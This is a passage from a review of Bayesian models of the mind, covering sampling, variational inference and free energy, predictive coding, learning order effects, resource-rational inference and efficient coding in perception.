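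But stopping sampling early can only pull estimates towards the anchor. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project, which Sanborn leads, reports two experiments with 200 adults in which people's estimates moved towards distant comparison values and away from nearby ones. A sampling theory needs another mechanism to explain the movement away from nearby values.

Successive answers from a local sampler should be correlated too. But correlation alone is poor evidence for MCMC because, as Vul and colleagues point out, someone who draws independently might remember old draws and reuse them. The detailed pattern of correlations is better evidence. When people repeatedly reproduce the same time interval, their errors are related to errors many trials earlier as well as to the most recent one. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) describe a comparison of three MCMC algorithms on this task in *The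 samplr package*. The one that best matched people's responses runs several chains at once and occasionally swaps them, which produces mostly small steps and a few large jumps. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noise in Cognition* that such noise is useful because it lets the mind explore alternative hypotheses. Other theorists explain why an ambiguous picture flips between two interpretations by describing a chain that moves between them.

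Local sampling may also explain why people are bad at producing random sequences. When asked to name heights as if drawing them out of a hat, people take steps that are too small, change direction too seldom and almost never repeat a height immediately. Small steps are typical of MCMC, but a plain Metropolis chain repeats its current value whenever it rejects a proposal. *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (2024) compared six MCMC algorithms with people's sequences. The algorithm that matched them best used the slope of the distribution to choose its proposals, ran several chains and tended to keep going in the same direction.

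### Bayesian without probabilities

Sanborn and Chater conclude that a brain could be Bayesian without representing probabilities at all. A fair die lands on six a sixth of the time, but nothing inside the die stands for the number 1/6. Similarly, a brain could produce hypotheses at rates that match their probabilities without storing or calculating those probabilities.

*The sampling brain* (Sanborn and Chater, 2017) illustrates this with the Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network from the 1980s. Each unit is on or off, and any two units can have a positive or negative connection. The network picks a unit, adds up its connections from the other units that are on, and switches it on or off at random, with odds that depend on the total. At a total of 0 the unit comes on half the time, at +2 about 88 per cent of the time, and at −2 about 12 per cent. After enough updates, the network visits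 each pattern in proportion to its probability. This procedure is *Gibbs sampling*, a form of MCMC that redraws one unknown at a time. If some units are held fixed to represent evidence, the network samples the other units from their distribution given that evidence.

Icard builds a small network of this kind with units for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Its ten connections determine the probabilities of all 32 possible rooms and the answers to 80 questions, such as how likely a room is to have a chair if it has a window and a lamp (0.81) or a stove and a sink (0.24). A version with 40 objects would cover more than a trillion rooms with 780 connections. This answers an old objection to Bayesian theories, that nobody could store a probability for everything they might be asked.

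A Metropolis step still has to compare how plausible two hypotheses are, and the totals in a Boltzmann machine serve the same purpose, so "without probabilities" is a slight overstatement. The brain can do without the normalised probability of any single hypothesis, which is intractable. To state that probability, a person has to generate cases and count them, so people may choose sensibly and still be bad at stating probabilities. Sanborn and Chater argue that a chain exploring only one cluster of likely hypotheses would produce familiar reasoning errors, such as judging "A and B" more probable than A. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) adds an adjustment for small counts, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* extends the approach to choices, confidence and response times.

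Icard uses the idea to explain what a degree of belief is, proposing that for many everyday judgements it is a propensity of the person's internal model. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had described it as the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief. On Icard's account, someone is 81 per cent confident that a room with a window and a lamp has a chair if their model would produce a chair in 81 per cent of such rooms. The propensity can be precise even though nobody feels the difference between 0.81 and 0.82, just as a loaded die can have a precise bias that its owner does not know. It can also be consistent even when the person's answers are inconsistent, because each answer depends on only a few draws.

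Icard acknowledges that the proposal does not cover every judgement. If a die has five red faces and one green, any adult asked to bet on a single roll will say red. A person who relied on one draw would say green a sixth of the time, and one who took the majority of three draws would still say green about 7 per cent of the time. People must have some other way of settling obvious cases. The proposal also runs into difficulty if people oversample high-stakes outcomes. A hiker who sees a snake may immediately think of a poisonous one, despite knowing that poisonous snakes are rare in the area. Icard is inclined to say that the hiker's mind really is treating the danger as probable. That preserves the theory, but it attributes to the hiker a belief that the hiker would reject on reflection.

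### How many draws?

Any correct sampler gives the same answers as the ideal observer if it takes enough draws, but it can give very different ones with only one or two. A theorist who is free to choose the number of draws can therefore explain both good and bad performance. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei raised a version of this objection in 2008. They wrote that if the data had required 20 samples per person, they would have regarded the sampling account as much the same as the Bayesian one. Since two samples were enough, they thought the two accounts "have to be viewed as qualitatively distinct".

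Vul and colleagues reply that the number is not arbitrary, because the number of draws worth taking depends on how long each draw takes and how much an error matters. This would be a strong answer if researchers measured both first and then predicted the number. In the 25 betting studies they could predict only whether it would rise or fall, because nobody knows how long a draw takes. The problem is worse for MCMC, because Vul and colleagues count exact, independent draws. Each of these may require many steps of a chain, so "one sample" in their argument could be hundreds in someone else's model.

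A better reply is that the number of draws has to explain several things at once. *SAMPLING* describes a study of poker players in which those whose probability judgements were more consistent with one another were also more accurate, as they should be if better players take more draws. But almost any random error would reduce both consistency and accuracy. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) describes a more specific case, in which people repeatedly predict where a hidden helicopter will drop its bags. In the model, taking few draws makes people repeat their last prediction if they start from it, and biases them towards an outside value if the task makes them start there. Taking few draws therefore predicts two different errors, depending on the starting point, which the experimenter controls, and an ideal observer with random slips added to its responses would make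 neither.

Researchers have more freedom in choosing the sampling algorithm than in choosing the number of draws. Plain Metropolis sampling can explain anchoring, but the algorithm that best matched repeated time intervals needed several chains, and the one that best matched random sequences also needed momentum. The University of Warwick group concedes that researchers have used different algorithms to explain different biases, and that the data available when its project began were not enough to distinguish between the algorithms. The project's first aim is to find a single algorithm that fits all the tasks.

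## Variational inference: beliefs as the best simple fit

The commuter could keep a short description of where the bicycle probably is, such as "40 metres along the rack, give or take 5", instead of imagining complete pictures of the station. They would then adjust the two numbers until the description fits the evidence as well as possible. This is *variational inference*, which means choosing the distribution closest to the posterior from a family of simple distributions.

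The main attraction of variational inference is that a simple approximation can save storage and computation. Fully describing 30 jointly Gaussian unknowns takes 495 numbers, but treating them as independent takes only 60, a mean and a variance for each. Gershman and Beck (2017), in *Complex Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a simple distribution may never match the posterior exactly, but the best one may be good enough and take less computation to find than a large set of samples. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, thinks the scale of the brain's problem makes variational methods the reasonable assumption. This is an engineering argument and needs support from behavioural evidence. The account can be tested, because theorists can work out from the chosen family of distributions which errors people should make, and people should make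 the same ones each time.

Friston has developed the most ambitious version, a theory of the whole brain. Jeffrey Beck, Peter Dayan, Nathaniel Daw and Samuel Gershman have worked on narrower versions, mostly about neural circuits and learning.

### Free energy

To find the closest distribution, an observer needs a measure of closeness. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a candidate belief q about latent variables z, given observations o, it is

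D(q ‖ posterior) = Σ q(z) × [log q(z) − log p(z | o)]

where the sum runs over every possible state z. The divergence is zero if the candidate matches the posterior and positive otherwise. The observer can't calculate it directly, because the formula contains the posterior, which is what the observer is trying to find. But the observer can replace the posterior with p(z, o), the prior times the likelihood, which is easy to compute for any one state. The result is the *variational free energy*:

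F(q) = Σ q(z) × [log q(z) − log p(z, o)]

The prior times the likelihood equals the posterior times p(o), the troublesome denominator of Bayes' rule. Its logarithm is therefore log p(z | o) + log p(o). Since the probabilities in q add up to one, log p(o) comes out of the sum, which leaves

F(q) = D(q ‖ posterior) − log p(o)

The observations are fixed, so log p(o) is the same for every candidate q. Changing q to lower the free energy therefore brings it closer to the posterior by the same amount, and the observer never has to know p(o).

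In the urn problem, prior times likelihood was 0.32 for urn A and 0.24 for urn B. An observer who believes the two urns are equally probable has a free energy of 0.5 × log(0.5/0.32) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.24), or 0.590 with natural logarithms. Other beliefs give other values:

| Belief that the marble came from urn A | Free energy |
|---|---|
| 0.40 (the prior) | 0.639 |
| 0.50 | 0.590 |
| 0.57 (the posterior) | 0.580 |
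| 0.70 | 0.615 |

The free energy is lowest at the exact posterior, and none of these calculations uses the sum of 0.56. That sum can be recovered from the minimum, since 0.580 is −log 0.56. This quantity, −log p(o), measures how surprising the observation is. The free energy can never fall below it, which is why Friston describes a brain that minimises free energy as keeping its surprise low.

So far the observer has gained little, because the free energy is itself a sum over every state. With two urns that doesn't matter, but the dark bedroom with a hundred edges had about 2 × 10⁹⁰ arrangements. Restricting q makes the sum manageable. The most common restriction is the *mean-field approximation*, which treats the unknowns as independent. Suppose the edges form a ten-by-ten grid with eight possible orientations each, and the prior favours alignment between neighbours. There are 180 neighbouring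 pairs, each with 64 combinations of orientations, so the free energy of a mean-field belief needs only about 12,000 terms for the prior and a few thousand others.

The observer adjusts the belief about each edge in turn to suit the current beliefs about its neighbours, repeating the process until nothing changes. Beliefs about neighbouring edges can therefore still bring each other into agreement, which they could not do if the observer judged each edge separately. However, the final belief contains no information about which errors would occur together.

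Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, points out that if q can be any distribution, minimising free energy is exact Bayesian inference. Any distinctive predictions the account makes about perception must therefore come from restrictions on q.

### The errors of a mean-field observer

Suppose someone sees an unfamiliar ball. A small ball nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image, so the ball's size and distance are both uncertain, and if one is larger than it seems, the other probably is too. Let the posterior over size and distance be Gaussian, with each scaled to have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them.

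The best mean-field fit gets both means right, but it gives each unknown the variance it would have if the observer knew the other exactly, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This makes the observer overconfident. A range that should contain the true size 95 per cent of the time does so only about 61 per cent of the time.

The observer has also lost the correlation between size and distance. If they walk over and find that the ball was one unit farther away than they thought, they should raise their estimate of its size by 0.9 units. Someone who kept only the mean-field belief would not change the estimate, and would have to go back to the original image to correct it.

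The overconfidence depends on which direction of the divergence the observer minimises. D(q ‖ posterior) heavily penalises a belief that gives weight to states with almost no posterior probability, so the best fit tends to be narrow. If the bicycle is equally likely to be at either end of a long rack, the best single Gaussian usually covers one end and misses the other. Some methods minimise the reverse divergence, D(posterior ‖ q), which penalises a belief for missing states with high posterior probability. The best Gaussian is then centred on the middle of the rack, where the bicycle almost certainly isn't, and is wide enough to cover both ends. For the ball, the reverse divergence gives each unknown its correct variance of 1, but the fit still omits the correlation.

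A sampler that takes 20 independent draws would typically misjudge the ball's mean size by about 0.22, whereas the mean-field estimate is exactly right. But the sampler's estimate of the variance would typically fall between about 0.7 and 1.3, much closer to the true value than the mean-field estimate of 0.19. More draws would shrink both of the sampler's errors, but more thinking time would not make a mean-field observer any less overconfident.

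In practice the contrast is less clear. A local sampler that stops early also makes systematic errors, such as anchoring. Gershman and Beck warn that variational algorithms can include randomness, such as in where they start, and that a fixed but poor method of inference can produce responses that look random to an experimenter. They note that researchers have rarely compared the two approaches directly as explanations of the same behaviour.

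### Predictive coding

*Predictive coding* is the best-known proposal for how neurons might minimise free energy. One set of neurons represents the brain's current estimate and predicts sensory input. Another set signals the errors, which are the differences between the predicted and actual input.

In the block problem, sight indicates a width of 50 mm with a variance of 1, and the prior has a mean of 45 mm and a variance of 4. Suppose the estimate starts at 45 mm.

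1. Each error is divided by its variance. The sensory error is (50 − 45)/1 = 5, which pushes the estimate up. The prior error is (45 − 45)/4 = 0.
2. The estimate moves by a fraction of the difference between the two errors. If the fraction is 0.4, it moves to 47 mm.
3. The errors are now 3 and 0.5, so the estimate moves to 48 mm, then 48.5 mm, and so on.

The estimate settles at 49 mm, where both errors equal 1 and cancel. This is the reliability-weighted average, 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 45, but no neuron has to compute the weights. In a larger network, each level's estimate supplies the prior for the level below. Feedback connections carry predictions down and feedforward connections carry errors up.

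The main physiological evidence comes from neurons that respond less to predictable stimuli. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the part of the scene they cover. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard explained this with a two-level network trained on natural images. Long edges are common in such images, so the upper level can predict the middle of a line from its ends. The error neurons below, which respond to the difference between the prediction and the input, then respond weakly. When Rao and Ballard removed the feedback, 82 per cent of the model's error neurons lost the effect. Gershman's textbook, *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, notes that inactivating the next visual area in monkeys also strongly reduces the effect. It also describes neurons in the mouse visual cortex that respond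 more when the visual scene no longer moves as expected while the animal is running.

These findings support the idea that some neurons signal prediction errors. They are weaker evidence for variational inference, because a network that computed only a single best estimate, without representing uncertainty, could signal errors in the same way. Gershman's textbook describes how predictive coding represents uncertainty as an open problem. Rao and Ballard acknowledged that inhibition between neurons in the same area might explain some of the effects.

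Gershman's 2019 paper separates predictive coding from the *free energy principle*, Friston's more general claim that the brain minimises free energy. To get from the principle to predictive coding, Friston and colleagues had to assume that:

- the generative model is a hierarchy, in which causes at each level produce those at the level below;
- the approximate posterior treats the unknowns as independent, both within and between levels;
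- each part of that posterior is Gaussian;
- a simple curve around the most probable state can stand in for the true free energy (the *Laplace approximation*);
- the brain improves its estimate by gradient descent, taking small steps in whichever direction lowers the free energy.

Evidence for prediction errors therefore supports this set of assumptions, and a failure to find such errors would not refute the free energy principle. The Laplace approximation has another drawback. A brain that used it would no longer be minimising the true free energy, and Gershman notes that nothing guarantees it would reach a sensible answer. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) likewise sets out the mathematics of a widely used version of the principle to expose its assumptions.

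Friston also extends the principle to action, proposing that people act to minimise the free energy they expect in future. This requires the further assumption that people treat the outcomes they want as the ones they expect. Gershman argues that if the probabilities people assign to outcomes simply mirror their utilities, the theory is ordinary Bayesian decision theory in different notation. Kenny keeps the idea that action fulfils predictions but derives it with standard mean-field methods, without expected free energy. Someone can therefore accept a variational account of perception and reject much of what Friston has built on it.

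### Learning to infer

Fitting a new approximation to every image takes time. In *amortised inference*, the observer instead learns a mapping from evidence to approximate posterior and reuses it for each new image. The name comes from accounting, where a business spreads the cost of a purchase over the years the item is in use.

An early example is the Helmholtz machine, which Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 1995. It has two sets of connections. The first is a generative model, which produces simulated data from hidden causes, and the second takes data and computes probabilities for their possible causes. The generative model can supply training data for the second set, because each simulated example comes with the causes that produced it. After training, the network needs only one pass through the second set to interpret a new image.

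Suppose fitting a belief from scratch takes 50 steps, using a learned mapping takes one, and learning the mapping takes 100,000. Learning the mapping saves steps overall after about 2,040 uses. It would waste steps on a puzzle that someone solves once, but a person judges the edges and distances of objects many thousands of times a day. Amortisation therefore moves most of the computation from the moment of decision to an earlier period of learning, and it could explain how people recognise a scene in a fraction of a second.

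However, a mapping with limited capacity works best on the problems that were common during learning. For example, a person might judge the size of blocks by combining sight and touch, always giving sight the same weight. Suppose that estimates from touch have a standard deviation of 2 mm, and estimates from sight have one of 1 mm in good light and 4 mm in dim light. The ideal weight for sight is then 0.8 in good light and 0.2 in dim light. The fixed weight with the smallest average squared error is about 0.62 if nine in ten blocks appear in good light, and 0.32 if half do. Two people who had practised under different conditions could therefore make different errors on the same block in the same dim light.

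Ernst and Banks's results rule out a mapping this crude, because their observers changed the weights from trial to trial as the display became noisier. But a mapping that also took the amount of noise as an input could have produced those results. Some theorists use amortisation to explain why people neglect base rates. Amortisation is also compatible with sampling, because a learned mapping could supply good starting points for a chain.

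### Why the order of learning matters

The best-developed behavioural argument for variational inference comes from experiments on learning. Suppose people learn to diagnose two invented diseases. The early patients all have fever and a rash, and they have disease E. The later patients all have fever and a cough, and they have disease L. The two groups are the same size.

People tend to choose E, the disease they learned about first, for a patient with only a fever, but L, the disease they learned about later, for a patient with a rash and a cough. Psychologists call this *highlighting*. Standard Bayesian models of learning have trouble explaining it because they usually give every trial equal weight, which makes the two diseases symmetrical. A model that only forgot old trials would explain the second choice but not the first.

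Daw, Courville and Dayan (2008) studied these order effects in *Semi-rational models of conditioning*. Sanborn and Silva (2013), in *Constraining Bridges Between Levels of Analysis*, report that Daw and colleagues started with a Kalman filter, a Bayesian model that learns how strongly each cue predicts an outcome, and made it treat the strengths as independent after each trial. This is *assumed density filtering*, a variational method for evidence that arrives piece by piece.

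A simplified version shows how the order effect arises. A score of +1 stands for disease E and −1 for disease L, and each patient's score is the sum of their symptoms' weights. Every weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After seeing both kinds of patient, an exact learner gives fever a weight of 0, rash +1 and cough −1, and favors neither disease on either test.

The mean-field learner goes wrong during the early patients. The first patient shows that the weights of fever and rash add up to 1, so each gets a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. An exact learner would also remember that if one weight is higher than 0.5, the other must be lower, so a second identical patient would add nothing. The mean-field learner discards this correlation and treats each repetition as new evidence about fever on its own. The variance therefore halves with every patient, reaching 1/128 after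 seven.

The first patient with fever and a cough then surprises the learner. Because the learner is already almost certain about fever, nearly all of the correction goes to cough, which ends up at −1.49, while fever stays at 0.49. Fever alone now suggests E, while rash and cough together add up to about −0.99, which suggests L. Both halves of the effect come from overconfidence that built up because the learner discarded one correlation.

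*Blocking* is a harder test. If an animal or a person first learns that a light predicts food, and then sees the light and a tone together before food, they learn little about the tone. This is forward blocking. In backward blocking the pair comes first and the light alone comes later, and people then lower their opinion of the tone even though it is absent. The same simple model, with food worth 1, gives the following weights for the tone:

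| Training | Exact learner | Mean-field learner |
|---|---|---|
| Light and tone together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Light alone, then together (forward blocking) | 0 | 0 |
| Together, then light alone (backward blocking) | 0 | 0.5 |

People show both kinds of blocking, but the backward kind is weaker. In one experiment that Sanborn and Silva cite, the difference was between 10 and 20 per cent of the range of the response scale. The exact learner predicts no difference, and the mean-field learner predicts no backward blocking, because learning about an absent tone requires the correlation it discards. Daw, Courville and Dayan had to blend the two learners to reproduce both highlighting and backward blocking, and the blend is an extra assumption. They also suggested that it might be too early to build mental limitations into such models, and that a purely Bayesian learner with a richer model of a changing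 environment might do as well.

Sanborn and Silva obtained the effects without a blend, starting from a different model, John Kruschke's *locally Bayesian learning* (2006). In this model, one module learns which cues deserve attention and another learns what the attended cues predict. Each module follows Bayes' rule but receives only brief messages from the other. This saves a great deal of memory, because with three cues and one outcome the two modules together track 539 combinations of weights, whereas a single exact learner would have to track 13,824. Kruschke's model reproduced the order effects, apparently because the messages caused rapid shifts of attention.

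But Kruschke had chosen the messages to fit the data. Sanborn and Silva kept the two modules and asked which messages would keep their joint belief as close as possible to the exact posterior after each trial. They used the reverse divergence, so each module got exactly the right belief about its own weights on that trial, and the approximation lost only the dependence between modules. The resulting model still produced highlighting and stronger forward than backward blocking with Kruschke's parameters, so these effects did not require rapid shifts of attention. The errors accumulated because the model used each approximate posterior as the prior for the next trial.

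The two models also make different predictions. If each of two cues predicts a reward on its own but the pair together predicts no reward, the Sanborn and Silva model learns the pattern and Kruschke's does not. Humans and other animals can learn it. Kruschke had proposed adding a separate unit for the combination of cues, so this result isn't decisive, but it is better evidence for the Sanborn and Silva model than another fit to highlighting would be.

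Paskewitz and Jones (2023), in *A statistical foundation for derived attention*, extend the approach with a variational learner that estimates how important each cue is in general while it learns what the cue predicts. In simulations, it reproduces backward blocking and several known effects of attention. Unlike earlier models of this type, it also predicts that people will pay less attention to a cue after backward blocking.

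### Stable biases and erratic answers

In his review, Sanborn concludes that stable biases are easier to explain with variational approximations, and variability with sampling. Highlighting is a good case for the variational account because its direction is consistent and follows from the order of the trials. Assumed density filtering works well when examples arrive in random order but can settle on a wrong answer when they arrive in blocks, as they do in these experiments.

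Sampling explains differences between individuals and changes of mind better than variational inference does. In *The pigeon as particle filter*, Daw and Courville discuss a reanalysis of conditioning experiments which found that the smooth learning curves in textbooks come from averaging over animals. Individual animals learn suddenly, and their predictions keep fluctuating. A deterministic variational learner that saw the same trials would improve smoothly, while a sampling learner with only a few particles could improve suddenly. Sanborn adds that samples restrict a person's possible beliefs less, which leaves more scope for learning. However, researchers have studied variational explanations of behaviour much less than sampling ones, which may partly explain why they have fewer successes.

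Sampling and variational inference might also work together. Sanborn suggests that each region of the brain could draw samples, while a variational approximation determines the messages sent between regions. Highlighting should then vary randomly around a consistent bias, and the connections between regions should be no more complex than the simplified messages require. The first prediction would be easier to check, but a variational learner with noisy responses might produce the same pattern.

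### Is the choice of family arbitrary?

A critic can object that theorists are free to choose the family of distributions, so if one family does not produce the bias that people show, they can try another. Kruschke argued similarly in 2010 that statistics and computer science offer so many plausible approximations that borrowing one hardly constrains a theory. The blend in the Kalman filter model illustrates this problem. Gershman raises another difficulty, which is that mean-field approximations often work so well that their predictions are hard to tell from those of exact inference.

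Sanborn and Silva reply that a theorist can choose the family for independent reasons and then derive the rest. They based their choice on the psychological idea that attention and learning are separate processes. Once they had chosen two modules and a divergence, those choices determined what the messages contained. They could not find any divergence that Kruschke's messages minimised. A theorist who follows their approach can't adjust the bias directly and has to accept whatever errors the family implies in other tasks.

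This answers only part of the objection, because the choice of divergence still matters. For the ball, one direction gives a variance of 0.19 and the other gives 1. The generative model matters too, since making the unknowns independent eliminated backward blocking in the Kalman filter but only weakened it in the two-module model. A convincing test would fix all three choices using one task and then predict people's errors in another. The evidence from order effects doesn't yet meet that standard, because researchers knew about highlighting and blocking before they built the models.

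## Bounded inference: trading accuracy against the cost of computation

Theorists of *bounded inference* start from the limits on a person's time, memory and energy, whereas sampling and variational theorists start from an algorithm and work out which errors it would cause. Bounded-inference theorists assume that the mind uses whichever belief or procedure best balances accuracy against the computation required, and they try to derive the algorithm from that assumption. If they are right, many errors are not worth the effort of avoiding, and people should make fewer of them when accuracy matters more.

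### From "good enough" to the best affordable

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a good strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. Simon thought people often take the first option that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who has seven gambles to choose from and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, they may take it without looking at the remaining five.

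Satisficing leaves open how much thought a choice deserves, a question that artificial intelligence researchers worked on from the late 1980s. They called a program *bounded-optimal* for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a system for emergency medicine that kept narrowing its estimate of a patient's condition while estimating the value of further calculation. When that value fell to zero, the system recommended a treatment.

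Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people. The best procedure h, out of all those a brain can carry out, is the one that maximises

expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of running h

The cost is mainly the time and attention that the person could have spent on something else.

In the earlier anchoring example, a chain of guesses starts at 10 and each step closes on average a tenth of the remaining gap to 40. If each percentage point of error carries a penalty of 1 and each step a penalty of 0.4, another step is worth taking only while the gap is more than 4 points. The person should therefore stop after 20 steps, with an average answer of about 36. If the penalty for error were halved, they should stop after 13 steps, at about 32. On this view, anchoring is the error that remains when the accuracy gained from more thought would not justify the effort. Lieder and Griffiths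 report that many anchoring effects are consistent with such a trade-off.

People don't have to solve this equation themselves. Doing so would often take more effort than solving the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths think people have already acquired good procedures for most situations through evolution, childhood development and learning. Gershman and colleagues add that inherited rules would work well only in the situations they evolved for, so people also need some ability to weigh effort as they go. They cite experiments in which people chose between easier and harder tasks with different rewards, and made consistent trade-offs between reward and effort.

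Lieder and Griffiths turn the idea into a research method with five steps:

1. Define the problem that a mental ability solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms the mind might use, with their costs and the value of greater accuracy.
3. Find the algorithm in that class with the best balance.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they disagree, revise the problem or the assumed limits and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

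### An umbrella and a rival

If the algorithms in step two are samplers, step three gives the best number of draws. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford, in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, doubted that sampling models maximise performance minus cost. Lieder and Griffiths replied that the models they had cited do, including one with a fixed number of draws, which is the special case where every option has the same computational cost.

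Variational inference also fits this framework. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021) point out that it amounts to assigning zero cost to distributions in the chosen family and infinite cost to all others.

The two accounts predict different behavior when the stakes change. A mean-field observer with a fixed family of distributions would be just as overconfident about the size of a ball with $1,000 at stake as with nothing at stake. A bounded observer should switch to a more detailed belief if the reward justifies the extra computation.

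When computation is limited, the best procedure may also look nothing like Bayes' rule. Lieder and colleagues had a computer search for good ways to choose between gambles when little is at stake and one outcome is much more probable than the rest. It found a previously undescribed rule, in which a person checks only the payoffs for the most probable outcome and takes the first gamble whose payoff is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule on problems of this kind. Bounded accounts can therefore accept many of the simple rules that sceptics propose, provided those rules balance accuracy against computation well.

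People don't always find the best balance between accuracy and the cost of computation. In planning tasks, they achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and chose the same steps as the optimal strategy about 55 per cent of the time. When judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, people collect more evidence than would earn them the most per minute.

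### How a costly observer sees a coin

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues worked out what two different costs would do to the same simple inference. An observer watches a long series of coin flips and estimates the probability of heads. After each flip, the observer chooses the belief q that minimises

D(q ‖ posterior) + λ × C(q)

where D is the same divergence that variational inference minimises, C is the cost of holding the belief, and λ is how much that cost matters. The chosen belief becomes the prior for the next flip. If λ is zero, the observer is exactly Bayesian.

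The *precision cost* penalizes narrow beliefs, since a brain might need more neurons or more activity to represent a quantity precisely. The best compromise between accuracy and this cost is the exact posterior raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), which is flatter. The observer flattens the belief again after every flip, so old flips gradually lose their influence. When λ is 0.5, the latest flip counts as two thirds of a flip, the one before as four ninths, and all the flips together never count as more than two. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues derived this forgetting from the precision cost rather than assuming it.

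An observer with this cost never settles on a belief, however long the series. The order of the flips affects the estimates, which are on average too close to a half. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is (p + λ)/(1 + 2λ).

The *unpredictability cost* instead makes it expensive to believe that the world is hard to predict. A fair coin is the most expensive kind to believe in, and a coin that always lands heads costs nothing. This pushes estimates away from a half. More evidence doesn't remove the error, because the observer pays the cost again at every flip. With λ at 0.5, the two costs give these estimates:

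| True probability of heads | Precision cost (average estimate) | Unpredictability cost (after many flips) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Suppose the precision cost is high, with λ at 1.5. After a long run of heads, an observer with this cost puts the probability of heads at 0.625, and a single tail lowers it to 0.475. If the coin is fair, the observer changes their mind about which side it favours every two flips on average.

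An observer with an unpredictability cost seldom changes their mind. Their estimate settles near 0.84 when there have been more heads than tails, and near 0.16 when there have been more tails. In a long series of fair flips, the lead switches between heads and tails surprisingly rarely, and the side that leads for longer is ahead about 82 per cent of the time on average. The observer therefore spends most of the experiment convinced that a fair coin is heavily biased. If the coin actually lands heads 51 per cent of the time, they may believe for roughly 10,000 flips that it favours tails.

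Prat-Carrabin and colleagues did not fit either model to data. They note that people overestimate small probabilities in some experiments on risky decisions, as the precision cost predicts, and underestimate the probability of rare events they learn about from experience, as the unpredictability cost predicts. These matches are weaker support than they seem, because a theorist could choose whichever cost suits the experiment.

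Mistaken beliefs could produce the same errors. Someone who thinks coins change over time should give old flips less weight, and someone who thinks most processes are predictable should exaggerate a bias. The complete class theorem shows that any set of choices is optimal under some prior. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues reply that a model with a cost predicts how errors change from one condition to another, whereas a theorist who relies on mistaken beliefs must also explain how the beliefs change. They suggest testing people on coins with many biases, because most existing experiments use equal odds, where both models give the correct answer on average if the costs are low.

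### Scarce neurons and common stimuli

The senses have limited resources too. Neural activity uses so much energy that only about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons can be highly active at once, according to an estimate cited by Lieder and Griffiths. The *efficient coding* hypothesis, which goes back to Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow in the mid-twentieth century, is that sensory neurons use their limited capacity to transmit as much information as possible. If so, they should represent common stimuli more precisely than rare ones.

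This may explain errors that look like the opposite of Bayesian inference. People see an almost vertical line as more tilted than it is. A prior should have the opposite effect, because vertical lines are more common than slightly tilted ones. Wei and Stocker (2015), in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, showed that a Bayesian observer whose senses encode information efficiently would often make errors in the same direction as people.

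Suppose each tilt below 10° is twice as common as each tilt between 10° and 20°. An efficient brain could represent tilt on an internal scale with one step per degree up to 10° and one step per two degrees after that. Noise then moves each reading up or down by two steps, with equal probability. A line tilted by 10° belongs at step 10, so the brain reads either step 8 or step 12.

If the reading is 8, the true position is 6 or 10, so the tilt is 6° or 10°. If the reading is 12, the true position is 10 or 14, so the tilt is 10° or 18°. Both possibilities are equally probable in each case, because each step covers the same share of all lines. The best estimates are therefore 8° and 14°, which average 11°. The observer has used the correct prior but still sees the line, on average, as more tilted than it is, because the same noise covers more degrees on the side where the scale is coarser. If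 the brain measured all tilts equally precisely, the same prior would pull its estimates towards vertical.

In Wei and Stocker's model, the bias at any stimulus value θ depends only on how common the values around it are:

bias(θ) = constant × slope of 1/p(θ)²

where p(θ) is the prior. There are limits to what this can explain. As *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) shows, estimates that are posterior averages can never vary more than the true values do, so a Bayesian observer can't exaggerate every difference. They also can't overestimate at every value.

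The main attraction of efficient coding may be that it gives theorists less freedom. In most Bayesian models, they can choose the prior and the likelihood separately. Wei and Stocker, in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, derive both from how often each stimulus occurs in nature. Using the natural frequencies of orientations, their model reproduces the errors people make when judging tilt and predicts how neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to different orientations.

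Newly learned priors don't seem to have the same effect. In *Motion direction biases around the clock*, people judged directions of motion in sessions where one direction was much more common than the others. When rightward motion was common, people often answered "left" when they made errors, but they seem to have been falling back on the horizontal axis when unsure, rather than being repelled from the common direction. When a diagonal direction was common, they avoided it without favouring its opposite. This is only weak evidence against Wei and Stocker, since a few sessions may not be enough to change how sensory neurons represent motion.

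### What should the senses preserve?

The code that transmits the most information isn't always the most useful. In *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) combine the goals of coding and inference, judging a code by the posteriors it makes possible. Their theory includes a prior over stimuli, a model of how neurons respond to them, a limit on neural resources, and a loss function that measures how bad each possible posterior would be. Classic efficient coding is the special case in which the loss is the posterior's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty.

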